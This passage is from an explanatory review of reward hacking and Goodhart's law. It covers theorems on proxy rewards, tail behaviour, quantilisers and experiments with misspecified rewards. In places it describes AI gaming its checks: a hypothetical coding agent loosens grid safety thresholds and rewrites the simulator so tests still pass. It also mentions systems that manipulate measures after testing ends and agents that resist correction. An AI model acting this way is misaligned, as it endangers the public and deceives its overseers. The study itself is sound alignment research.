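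With ten switches, there are 1,024 settings, and the agent's early results are more misleading. Suppose that one setting causes a crash, worth 0 to people and 1 to the agent. Each of the other 1,023 has the same value to the agent as to people, and these values are spread evenly from 0 to 0.9. The average human value is 0.45 before optimisation. It rises to 0.79 at optimisation strength k = 13, where the chance of a crash is still only 4%, and falls to 0.12 at k = 50. Designers who stopped testing at k = 13 would have seen the average improve, with only an occasional crash.

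Cross and colleagues take their results as a reason to limit optimisation, for instance with a *quantiliser*, which picks at random from a top-scoring share of the options instead of taking the highest-scoring one. At the ten-switch junction, a quantiliser using the top 10% would crash about 1% of the time and achieve an average human value of 0.85.

Theorem 4.2 gives more reason for hope. If people regard some states as perfect, a catastrophic agent must be wrong about all of them. When human values take at least three levels, it must also be wrong about one more state. If 300 of 1,024 settings were perfect, any test that allowed disagreement on less than 29% of the 1,024 would exclude every catastrophic agent. An agent that passed could still do harm if it valued a terrible state as highly as the perfect ones, because the outcome would then depend on how it chose between them.

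The weakest part of this framework is the test, which treats every state alike. A railway engineer would check the crash setting first and reject an agent that gave it the top score, however well the agent did on the rest. But checking this way helps only with disasters the designers have already thought of.

### Continuous worlds

The second framework replaces the list of states with points in an n-dimensional space, where each coordinate lies between 0 and 1. These points could represent the positions of atoms in a box. The human and agent value functions are both continuous and cover the whole range from 0 to 1. The designers draw states from some probability density and accept the agent if the chance that its value differs from the human value by more than a tolerance α is less than β. Theorem 5.1 shows that for every human value function, and for any α and β above zero, a catastrophic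 agent can pass this test.

The proof constructs the agent's values by adding a narrow spike to the human values at the worst state, which raises the agent's value there to 1. A few other adjustments make this the agent's only favourite state. If the spike is narrow enough, the chance of sampling it falls below any given β. Designers who tested the worst state itself would rule out a fully catastrophic agent, but an agent that reduced human value to just above the minimum could still pass.

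Cross and colleagues concede that the agent in this proof is "not particularly natural". They expect that, under a strict test, the most natural agents would have values well aligned with people's. The theorem proves that a catastrophic agent exists, but not how likely training is to produce it.

In many dimensions, a region can be wide in every direction and still almost impossible to find by random sampling, so an error need not look as contrived as a spike in one dimension. In 100 dimensions, a cube that spans 87% of the range in every direction takes up only about a millionth of the space. An agent could be wrong throughout such a cube, with no sharp spike anywhere, and a million random tests would have a fair chance of missing it. The neural network that misclassified points on two spheres had errors of this kind. This makes the problem the theorem describes less artificial, but it doesn't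 show that trained agents tend to make their errors in the worst states.

### Rewards that mention everything

The third framework deals with the gap that Neth pointed out. The agent's values now rise with every attribute that people care about, and it differs from people only in how it trades one attribute against another. Such an agent always ends up on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of states where no attribute can rise unless another falls. If the attributes are bounded, an η-catastrophic agent of this kind exists if and only if some state on the frontier is worth η or less to people (Theorem 6.1).

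In the recommender example, a feed with revenue at 10 and everything else at zero is on the frontier, because raising anything else would mean giving up revenue. But it is worth only 10 to the designer, less than the 14.1 that resulted from leaving two attributes out of the reward altogether. Optimising a reward with a weight of 1 on revenue and 0.01 on each of the other attributes would produce a feed close to this one, with a true value of 10.3.

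A moderate error in the weights does much less damage. If the designer gives revenue twice the weight of each of the other attributes, the system ends at a true value of 18.9, compared with 20 for correct weights and 17.6 at the start. The designer remains better off than at the start however long optimisation continues. The agent can't drive the true value to zero in this example either, since the state where every attribute is zero isn't on the frontier. Cross and colleagues show that complete catastrophe requires a state that is neither better nor worse than any other in every respect, which they describe as possible but not very natural. They consider regions where no such agent could do even partial harm equally unnatural.

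Small errors in weights can matter much more when a system acts over time. Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) give an example with three states. The system spends most of its time in a common state worth 0. To reach the goal, worth a large reward M, it must pass through an intermediate state worth −1, and after the goal it returns to the common state. Suppose M is 20 and each attempt to leave the common state succeeds one time in 100. A full cycle then takes 102 steps on average and yields a total reward of 19, or about 0.19 per step.

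Now suppose the designer thinks of the intermediate state as progress and rewards it with 1 instead of −1. The system then earns a proxy reward of 1 per step by staying there, whereas completing the cycle earns 21 in 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step. The system stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible. The reward included every state that mattered, and the error was a tenth of the value of the goal. Any reward above 0.2 for the intermediate state stops the system from leaving. Here a small change in the reward switches the system from the best policy to the worst, while the recommender's outcome changes gradually with the weights.

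### How many bits a safe reward needs

A reward with missing attributes or poor weights carries too little information about what its designer wants. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) calculate a minimum amount of information that a reward must carry for a highly capable system to optimise it safely.

In the model used by Marklund and colleagues, an outcome is a whole history, such as all the prompts, data and logs that a coding agent will ever see. The true reward gives each outcome a number between −1 and 1. The designer fixes a proxy reward before learning what the environment makes possible. The system then learns the environment completely and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Marklund and colleagues call both rewards *consequentialist* because they depend only on outcomes, not on the actions that lead to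 them.

They define catastrophe as performance below a safety threshold v, which lies between the *contemporary value* and the *primordial value*. The contemporary value is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. Such a policy is useless but mostly harmless. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by a random neural network will fall over and lie there. The primordial value is the best expected true reward from optimising a reward chosen with no information about the designer's wishes. A system that optimises such a reward with a complete understanding of the environment is much more dangerous, because it may rearrange the world into something that nobody wants.

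An outcome's *attainability* is the chance that a fully informed system could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments that might turn out to be the real one. Let a be the highest attainability of any outcome, and let b be the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward that goes with it. Theorem 1 then gives a lower bound on the information that a safe reward carries about the true one:

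bits ≥ (1/a) × [v log₂(v/b) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − b))].

The expression in square brackets is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability v and one that lands heads with probability b.

A simplified case explains both factors. Suppose one outcome in 100 is safe and the outcomes fall into a million groups. Only one group will be attainable, and the designer doesn't know which. The system will choose the outcome with the highest proxy reward in that group. To have a 50% chance of safety, the designer needs a reward that ranks a safe outcome highest in about half of the groups. Raising the chance from 1% to 50% takes 2.3 bits per group, or 2.3 million bits in total. Marklund and colleagues compare the reward to a contingency plan, which has to list enough safe outcomes that at least one is likely to be available.

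The 2.3 million bits come to only about 0.3 megabytes, the size of a short novel in plain text. Collecting them by asking people to choose between pairs of options would still take at least 2.3 million choices, since each choice carries at most one bit. For the bound to reach a terabyte, attainability would have to be about 3 in 10 trillion. The baseline matters much less. Lowering it from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the information needed for each group from 2.3 bits to 5.6. Meeting the bound also doesn't guarantee safety, because a reward could carry plenty of information about harmless details and none about the dangers.

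Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers for a coding agent: specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the theorem counts the bits needed to find a safe outcome, and describing that outcome can take many more. If one history in 100 is safe, pointing to a safe one takes about 7 bits, however long its full description is. Finding each outcome would take a terabyte only if about one history in 2 to the power of 8 trillion were safe. That is conceivable if the possible histories include every string of random data, but the length of a history doesn't show that safe ones are so rare.

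### Independence between outcomes

The bound depends on a very strong assumption, which Marklund and colleagues name as a limitation. Theorem 1 treats the true rewards of different outcomes as independent, so what a designer says about one outcome gives no information about any other. If the designer specifies that a blackout on Monday would be terrible, the system learns nothing about a blackout on Tuesday, or about the same blackout with one extra line in a log file. No designer's preferences are independent in this way, and reward models are trained on examples so that they will generalise to new ones.

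Their Theorem 2 relaxes this assumption. It groups outcomes into cells, and the system knows which outcomes belong to each cell. The true reward is the same throughout a cell and independent between cells, so one example reveals the true reward for its whole cell. A cell is attainable if the system can reach at least one outcome in it. The same bound holds, except that it uses the attainability of the most attainable cell instead of the most attainable outcome.

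They expect this to make little difference, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. In the extreme case, a cell's outcomes are either all attainable or all unattainable, so the cell is exactly as hard to attain as each of its members, and the bound stays at 2.3 million bits. But if a cell contains ten million outcomes, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the system can almost certainly reach at least one of them, and the bound falls to 2.3 bits. The bound can therefore differ by a factor of a million depending on how attainability is distributed within cells, which the theorem does not specify.

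Real cells are probably somewhere in between, and a single very attainable cell is enough to make the bound small. One candidate comes from Marklund and colleagues' example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. The agent reduces outages by loosening the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then rewrites the simulator so that the tests still pass, and the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. If the agent did nothing, the company would keep the value of its present practices. If a reward could distinguish the histories in which the agent left the grid alone and treat them as one cell, that cell would be attainable in almost any environment, and the bound would shrink to a few bits. In the model, the reward would have to distinguish these histories by their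 effects alone, which may be difficult, but Theorem 2 doesn't imply that it takes millions of bits.

Marklund and colleagues note that designers can usually patch a failure they have identified, such as an agent that edits the simulator, but worry that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. The timing of the reward therefore matters as much as the independence of outcomes. The designer in the simplified case needs 2.3 million bits only because the reward must cover a million groups, of which 999,999 will never matter. A designer who could wait until the system had found out which group was attainable would need 2.3 bits, so Marklund and colleagues suggest that systems should keep learning about human preferences while they act. Van Roy illustrates this with the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. Before granting the wish, the genie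 could have asked whether he meant his food as well. This approach is close to the interactive remedy of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, and it has the same weakness if the person who answers can't judge the plan.

### Limited optimisation with very little information

Theorem 3, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, concerns weaker optimisation. The system starts from an even mixture of the best uninformed policies and chooses a new mixture, with a penalty for KL divergence from the old one. A parameter λ sets the weight of the proxy reward relative to the penalty, so a larger λ means stronger optimisation (Gans's λ works the other way). Marklund and colleagues prove that however few bits the designer can provide, there is some proxy reward and some λ above zero for which the system does better than the contemporary value. The proof assumes finitely many policies and outcomes,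 and otherwise requires only that the starting policies sometimes differ in true value.

The proof uses a proxy reward equal to a small fraction η of the true reward plus independent random noise. (This η is unrelated to the one in η-catastrophic.) When optimisation is very weak, the noise cancels out on average, so true value initially rises at a rate of η times the variance in true value among the starting policies. For two such policies worth 0.4 and 0.6, with η at 0.1, the expected gain is initially 0.001 per unit of λ.

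So the guaranteed gain can be tiny. Marklund and colleagues claim more in their abstract, that constraining capabilities by the right amount "yields valuable outcomes", but Theorem 3 neither sets a minimum size for the improvement nor identifies the right λ. The theorem also covers a proxy reward chosen for the purpose, and not every reward behaves this way. The optimal mixture follows the same formula as the Boltzmann optimiser, for which the initial change in true value equals the covariance between the agent's values and the human's. At the four-setting railway junction this covariance is −0.01, so even the weakest optimisation does harm. At the ten-switch junction it is positive, and optimisation helps over a wide range of strengths. When a designer should stop optimising depends partly on the tails of the proxy's errors.

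### Which errors are likely

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem applies to every reward that omits an attribute, but it requires a world where things can get bad enough. Cross and colleagues identify conditions under which at least one catastrophic reward passes the designers' test. Marklund and colleagues bound an average over all the things a designer might want, treating the values of different outcomes, or of different cells, as unrelated. None of these results gives the probability that a reward produced by actual training would be catastrophic.

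The ten-switch junction shows how far an existence result can be from a typical case. The catastrophic agent overvalues the single worst setting. If the error fell on a random setting instead, unlimited optimisation would lead the agent to that setting, and its human value would be 0.45 on average. The designers would, on average, lose everything that optimisation had gained, but they would be no worse off than if they had set the switches at random.

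How serious that is depends on what a random outcome is like. At this junction, most settings are tolerable. Marklund and colleagues consider worlds where almost all the outcomes a very capable system could bring about are worth close to nothing, while the present state is worth much more. An error in a random place would then be catastrophic, even if it missed the worst state. They make this an assumption of their model and support it with informal examples. People who disagree about the catastrophe claim may well accept all the theorems and disagree about this assumption.

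Errors aren't random either, because the training process that produces them has its own tendencies. Cross and colleagues would like to estimate how likely catastrophic values are by assuming that training favours simple functions, and there is some evidence that it does. But how simple a function is depends on the language used to describe it, and the choice of language can make any given function's probability as high or low as one likes. A definite estimate would require establishing which notion of simplicity applies to real training.

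The error in Van Roy's three-state example seems more likely to occur. People comparing two short clips of behaviour tend to prefer the one that seems to be leading to a good outcome, but a standard method of learning rewards from such choices treats the preference as a sign that the clip itself was good. Van Roy describes a 2017 experiment by Christiano and colleagues with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb a ladder to reach a key. They trained a reward function on people's choices between clips and then optimised a policy for it. The policy climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there.

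## Theorems on when further optimisation does harm

Further optimisation does harm only if some change in the system's policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. Skalse and colleagues showed that such a change exists if the two rewards are hackable, in this case over policies rather than outcomes. Whether they are hackable depends on which policies the system can choose from.

### Almost every proxy is hackable

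In the three-room house, rewarding only the attic and the bedroom never reverses the owner's ranking if each policy is a fixed list of rooms. But the ranking can reverse if the robot is allowed to act at random. Policy A cleans the attic 60% of the time and does nothing else, which earns 0.6 on both the proxy and the true reward. Policy B cleans the attic 50% of the time and always cleans the kitchen, which earns a proxy reward of 0.5 and a true reward of 1.5. The two rewards rank A and B in opposite orders, so the pair of rewards is hackable.

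The same thing happens in almost any environment, because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy performs each action in each situation, where the weights are the rewards for those actions. If the system can shift these frequencies slightly in any direction, and the two rewards weight them differently, some small shift will raise one sum and lower the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that, when all random policies are allowed, the only exceptions are when the two rewards rank every policy identically or when one of them gives every policy the same score.

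It doesn't help to consider only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, because both sets still allow small shifts in every direction. But for a finite set of policies, at least one unhackable proxy always exists that differs from the true reward and still distinguishes some policies.

The theorem shows that harm is possible, but not that it is likely or large. In the house, a robot that fully optimises the proxy cleans the attic and the bedroom every time, for a true reward of at least 2. The owner is better off than under A or B, even though the pair of rewards is hackable. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition counts policies that an optimiser would never find, such as one where a dishwashing robot solves climate change and leaves the dishes dirty. They worry more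 about simple policies with low proxy reward and high true reward. A system might learn one early in training, which would lead its designers to trust a proxy that later drives the true reward down.

### Light and heavy tails under a KL penalty

How much harm optimisation does depends partly on how often the proxy makes extreme errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study this for language models trained with a KL penalty. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is true value and X is error. A smaller penalty coefficient, β, means stronger optimisation. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than every exponential function of x, and light-tailed otherwise.

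For a light-tailed case, let V and X be independent and standard normal. Under the optimal policy, which follows Gans's formula with β in place of λ, the averages of V and X both rise to 1/β, and the KL divergence is 1/β² nats. Average true value is therefore 1 at 1 nat, 2 at 4 nats and 10 at 100 nats. It keeps rising with further optimisation, as it did under best-of-n sampling with the same kind of error.

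For a heavy-tailed case, keep V the same and let the chance that the error exceeds x be 1/x³ for any x above 1. This error has a standard deviation of 0.87, so it usually varies less than the normal error did. But a policy can now leave almost all its outputs alone and make a few with enormous scores slightly less rare:

| Score threshold | Original chance of exceeding it | New chance | KL cost in nats | Gain in average proxy reward |
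|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 1 in 10⁹ | 1% | 0.15 | 15 |
| 1 million | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 15 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 10²⁷ | 0.0001% | 0.00005 | 1,500 |

In the first row, the average true value rises by only about 0.00003, because scores above 1,000 come almost entirely from error. If the error were normally distributed, giving scores above 1,000 a 1% chance would require about 2,500 nats instead of 0.15.

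Kwa and colleagues prove that, for any heavy-tailed proxy, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. Giving scores above t a probability of c/t adds at least about c to the average. The KL divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of how much likelier those scores have become. For a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as t increases. Training won't necessarily find such a policy, since it is only one of many with high scores.

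They also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true value without limit. This result needs a thinner tail than their definition of light-tailed requires. An exponentially distributed error with mean 1 meets their definition, but as β falls towards 1, the average error grows without limit while the average true value rises only to 1. Below β = 1, there is no best policy. A tail thinner than every exponential, like that of the normal distribution, avoids the problem.

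### When the error depends on true value

The tail also matters when a system simply accepts outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. For the normal and heavy-tailed errors above, the average true value of the accepted outputs is:

| Share of outputs accepted | With normal error | With heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 31% | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| 9.5% | 1.25 | 1.28 |
| 0.11% | 2.36 | 0.31 |
| 1 in a million | 3.50 | 0.03 |

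Further optimisation eventually reverses the gains in true value when the error is heavy-tailed, but not when it is normal. A designer who measured true value only down to the top 10% would not see this difference.

Even with the heavy-tailed error, true value falls back towards its starting level of 0 but never below it. If the error is independent of true value, a better output is at least as likely to pass the threshold as a worse one, so the accepted outputs can't be worse on average than outputs taken without selection.

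Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think that real reward models violate it. They give an example where V is standard normal and the error is zero, except when V lies between −1 and 1, where the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true value. Yet as the threshold rises, the average true value climbs to about 0.74, drops to about 0.32 and then rises slowly towards 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but very high scores are easiest to reach with V near 1, the top of the range where errors occur.)

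The curve of true reward against optimisation strength need not have a single peak. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues that allows for steady improvement, reward hacking, immediate decline, or a decline followed by improvement. An imperfect proxy can also be harmless at any optimisation strength if it equals the true reward plus a constant, because it still ranks outputs correctly even though every score is wrong.

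### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used each model to score 30,000 strings of random tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and the larger one to score 16,000 texts from a chat model as well. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except that the distribution was ambiguous for the larger model's scores on random strings. They also searched for strings with unusually high rewards. A policy that produced the best string they found 1% of the time would diverge from the original policy by about 13 nats and raise its average reward by less than 0.03, so the trick in the heavy-tailed example would not work with that string.

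This is evidence against heavy tails in those two models, but the search covered only a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. The tests also measured the tail of the reward, not of the error, although a light-tailed reward usually means a light-tailed error. Light-tailed, independent error should prevent true reward from falling under optimisation, yet Gao and colleagues observed it falling. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that outputs with large errors also tend to have low true value. If so, a KL penalty alone can't explain why reinforcement learning from human feedback has worked as well as it has.

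Bounding the reward removes the heavy tail, but it can introduce a new misspecification. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards, which has no incentive to consider huge gains or losses. Another option is to change the penalty. KL divergence averages the logarithm of how much likelier each output has become. The *Rényi divergence* of order 2 instead takes the logarithm of the average, so a few outputs that become vastly more likely dominate it. For the three policies in the KL table, it comes to 11.5, 18.4 and 34.5 nats, so the penalty for the trick grows as the threshold rises. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reports experiments with rewards made artificially heavy-tailed. Under KL control, the reward used for evaluation rose and then fell as the proxy reward increased, while under higher-order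 Rényi penalties the two rewards moved together more consistently.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses the closely related chi-squared divergence to prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. The bound is the proxy reward times its correlation with the true reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the original policy. To use the bound, the designer must know the correlation, or at least not overestimate it.

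### Benign, weak and strong regimes

In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) classify what happens as the threshold on the proxy rises towards its maximum. They drop El-Mhamdi and Hoang's assumption that the error is independent of the goal.

| Regime | Correlation between proxy and true value among accepted options | Their average true value |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stays positive | Rises to its maximum |
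| Benign | Falls to zero | Rises to its maximum |
| Weak | Not specified | Stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Not specified | Falls to its minimum |

Further optimisation does no harm when the true value and the error are independent standard normal variables and the score is their sum. Among options scoring above 10, the correlation between score and true value is only about 0.14, so a higher score within that group is weak evidence of a better option. The group's average true value is still about 5, and it rises with the threshold.

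If true value and error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c, the average true value of accepted options grows as (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) times the threshold. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that true value varies more than the error, which guarantees that this ratio is positive. If the error varies more and tends to be high where true value is low, the ratio can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, average true value falls by 0.25 for every unit the threshold rises. But the proxy is then negatively correlated with true value even without selection, so tests on ordinary outputs would reveal the problem. Joint normality therefore doesn't produce a proxy that helps at first and harms later.

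When errors are independent, a heavy-tailed error and a light-tailed goal produce the weak regime, as in the comparison of accepted outputs. A heavy-tailed goal with a light-tailed error causes no Goodhart effect. If both are heavy-tailed, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier.

In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of the strong regime, average true value starts at 1 and heavy-tailed errors are linked to bad options, so that huge errors occur mainly where true value is near zero. Raising the threshold for accepting an option therefore drives average true value to zero. They find that this happens faster when the tail is lighter. At a threshold of 100, average true value is about 0.0001 if the chance of an error above x is 1/x², and about 0.000001 if it is 1/x³. But the threshold also admits 1 option in 10,000 in the first case and only 1 in a million in the second. If the system accepted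 the same share of options in both cases, average true value would be about the same, so the heavier tail's apparent advantage comes from measuring optimisation by the threshold.

The tail of the error distribution helps determine whether errors dominate the highest scores. If they do, the relationship between the errors and true value determines whether the highest-scoring options are average or terrible.

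### Why a policy turns away from the true reward

True reward can also fall without any extreme errors, because the environment limits what a policy can do. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain this geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They represent a policy by a list of numbers that record how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Each list is a point, and the possible points fill a *polytope*, a solid with flat faces and sharp corners. Expected reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so each reward function corresponds to the direction in which its expected reward rises fastest. Two reward functions rank all policies the same way exactly when the angle between their directions is zero.

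A two-dimensional version can be drawn on a map. The proxy reward rises fastest to the north and the true reward rises fastest to the north-east, so the two directions are 45° apart. A policy starts in the middle of the map and moves north. Each unit of distance raises the proxy reward by 1 and the true reward by 0.71. Both rewards rise as long as the angle is below 90° and nothing blocks the policy's path.

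Then the policy reaches a wall that runs almost east to west, with its western end tilted 10° to the north. The policy can't go straight north any more, but it can still raise the proxy reward by following the wall west. Each unit of distance now adds 0.17 to the proxy reward and subtracts 0.57 from the true reward. If the wall were tilted 60° instead, each unit would add 0.87 to the proxy reward and 0.26 to the true reward. In this two-dimensional case, the true reward falls only if the angle between the directions of the two rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy's direction and a line perpendicular to the wall.

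In a larger environment, the policy reaches many boundaries and may change direction at each. Karwowski and colleagues prove that on the steepest route, the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases from one stretch to the next. Later stretches therefore tend to be closer to perpendicular to the proxy's direction, which makes a fall in true reward more likely. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's shared resource has a similar effect once the system has used up the slack.

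Karwowski and colleagues measured how often this happens in small simulated environments, including grids, cliffs, branching trees and random networks of up to 512 states. They created proxies by mixing the true reward with a second random reward in varying proportions, then optimised each proxy more and more strongly. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. This figure counts falls of any size and depends on how they sampled the environments and rewards, so it doesn't estimate the risk for rewards that engineers design. It does show that the reversal can be fairly common, though not usual, even when nobody has chosen the proxy to fail.

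### Stopping early

The geometry gives a stopping rule for a designer who knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. The system should stop when the proxy gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times its rate in open space. With θ at 10°, it can continue until the gain falls to 17% of its open-space rate, but with θ at 45° it must stop at 71%. On the map, it would stop at the first wall, where the rate falls to 17%, and continue along the steeper one, where the rate is 87%.

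The rule guards against a fall in any true reward within the angle, so it often stops too soon. If the true reward on the map rose fastest to the north-west instead, following the first wall would raise it by 0.82 per unit of distance, and the designer would miss that gain by stopping. In the experiments of Karwowski and colleagues, early stopping prevented every fall in true reward, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the type of environment.

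The designer must supply the bound on the angle. If the true angle is larger, the system may do as badly as it would with no stopping rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the amount of training data or from expert judgements of the true reward. The method also requires the policy's action frequencies, which take a lot of computation to estimate in large environments.

### Quantilisers

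A quantiliser, the method that Cross and colleagues suggest, limits optimisation without an estimate of how far the proxy is from the true reward. It draws options from a trusted source, such as the actions a person might take, and picks at random from the top fraction q. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation that studies AI risk. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of a system whose objective is to win money on the stock market and takes no account of whether it crashes the market.

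A quantiliser that uses the top fraction q of actions makes no action more than 1/q times likelier than in the trusted source, so its expected harm is at most 1/q times the source's. If one action in a million from the source is disastrous, a quantiliser that uses the top 1% has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing a disastrous action, however badly the proxy overrates disasters. A KL penalty gives no such protection, since in the first row of the heavy-tailed example, a KL divergence of 0.15 nats was enough to make some outputs 10 million times likelier.

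*Embedded Agency* compares this to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely safe, but optimising as hard as possible might leave only bad apples. The paper also asks where trusted distributions come from. The designer needs to know how much harm the distribution does, including harm from actions too rare for anyone to have observed. Frequent use weakens the guarantee. A quantiliser with a 1-in-10,000 chance of disaster per choice, choosing once an hour, would have a 58% chance of at least one disaster in a year.

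The bound limits harm but doesn't guarantee much benefit. Accepting outputs above a threshold and picking one at random is quantilising, so the comparison of light and heavy tails also shows what different values of q achieve. With the heavy-tailed error, the top 9.5% has an average true value of 1.28, while the top 0.11% averages only 0.31. The designer can choose a safe q from the source's expected harm alone, but choosing the most useful q requires some knowledge of the proxy's errors.

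### Whether anyone can locate the breaking point in advance

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that designers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on how hard they optimise, because they can't know when to stop. Maier and colleagues say that trained models never satisfy their objective exactly, because the model is finite, the data are incomplete and training ends before finding the best solution. The objective is itself only a proxy for what the developers want. Developers can avoid the strong regime only if the resulting discrepancy has a thinner tail than the goal. Maier and colleagues consider this unlikely, since the discrepancy can grow in any of the many dimensions that the proxy leaves unconstrained. Nobody can check the tails, because the goal can't be written down mathematically. They conclude that the strong regime is a "plausible default"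 and that its starting point can't be found in advance. They add that capable agents in this regime would tend to resist correction, which could make the failure irreversible.

People can often judge an outcome that they couldn't have specified, and a designer can use such judgements to measure true value as optimisation increases. So the fact that nobody can write the goal down doesn't show that nobody can check. The argument is much stronger against using weak optimisation to predict when further optimisation will start to do harm. The light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors gave almost the same true value when the system accepted 9.5% of outputs, and very different values at 0.11%. The designer couldn't have predicted which value to expect at 0.11% by measuring average true value at 9.5%.

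The claim about the default has less support. Many unconstrained dimensions don't by themselves produce a heavy tail, and the two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed light-tailed. Even with a heavy tail, the strong regime requires large errors to coincide with bad outcomes, because true value never falls below its starting level on average if the error is independent of the goal. Competition for a shared resource can create that link, depending on the task and the environment.

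Maier and colleagues suggest stopping early with a safety margin or restricting the model's capacity. But a designer who doesn't know where the breaking point is can't tell whether the margin is wide enough or the model small enough, which is the same difficulty that Maier and colleagues raise against everyone else. Marklund and colleagues' Goldilocks' Law doesn't solve this problem either. To set a limit, the designer has to know something else, such as a bound on the angle between the rewards or on the harm that a trusted source of actions would do.

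A designer without such knowledge can still increase optimisation gradually and keep measuring true value, which would have given some warning in Gans's example. This works only if the first decline is mild enough to undo. *Embedded Agency* gives a reason to doubt that it always will be. Adversaries have an incentive to wait until testing ends before manipulating a measure, and a system's own optimisation may produce such adversaries only once it is powerful enough.

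## Experiments with reinforcement learning agents and learned reward models

A designer who strengthens optimisation step by step needs to see true value falling before the damage is serious. Experimenters can measure how it falls by defining a true reward, training a system on a flawed proxy and scoring the result on both. If they change only the strength of the optimiser, they can attribute any fall in true reward to that change. But they choose the proxy, so their results can't show how often rewards used in practice would fail in the same way.

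### Nine flawed rewards in four simulations

In 2022, Pan and colleagues ran the first systematic test of this kind. They trained agents in simulations of road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxies, paired each with a true reward, and varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. Under five of the nine proxies, larger networks earned less true reward. Under four of those five, the agents' behaviour changed abruptly at a certain network size.

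| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy | Kind of error | Did true reward fall as networks grew? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Wrong weight | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Wrong weight | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Uses average speed for journey time | Substituted or missing consideration | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a junction | Restricted scope | Yes, abruptly |
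| COVID-19 | Penalises illness too little | Wrong weight | No |
| COVID-19 | Ignores political cost | Substituted or missing consideration | Yes, abruptly |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Wrong weight | No |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | Substituted or missing consideration | No |
| Insulin | Uses health risk for cost of treatment | Substituted or missing consideration | Yes |

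The average-speed proxy applies to a junction where cars join a highway from a ramp. The agent controls some of the cars, and a model of human driving controls the rest. Agents with small networks merged and slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars and never merged.

An invented example shows why stopping raises the reward. Suppose 20 cars travel along a highway at 25 metres per second, but all 21 cars slow to 22 metres per second if another one merges. If the merging car stops instead, the average speed of all 21 rises from 22 to 23.8 metres per second. On a 2.2-kilometre road, the other 20 drivers' journeys also fall from 100 seconds to 88. But if the stopped car waits for ten minutes and then drives the same road in 88 seconds, the average journey for all 21 cars rises to 117 seconds. Stopping the car would also have raised the small networks' reward,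 so the larger networks differed only in their ability to find or carry out that strategy.

In Riverraid, the player flies a plane over a river and scores points by destroying enemies and passing checkpoints. Pan and colleagues gave agents a proxy reward for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and took the game score as the true reward. Larger networks steered better, so they survived longer and passed more checkpoints, and both rewards rose. Some agents found a bug that holds the plane still at the start of the level while the simulation keeps running, which earns a high proxy reward for doing nothing. Even so, larger networks did not do worse on average.

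It's debatable whether the stronger agents did worse in two of the five failures. In the COVID-19 simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, and kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Their true reward fell because Pan and colleagues included a political penalty for restrictions imposed before the public could see much illness. In the insulin simulation, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. At $0.32 a unit, the extra insulin cost more than it saved in emergency visits at $1,350 each. This is a failure for a patient who needs the cheapest treatment, but a richer patient might prefer the proxy. Both proxies leave out something that somebody values, but how bad the outcome is depends on whose values define the true reward.

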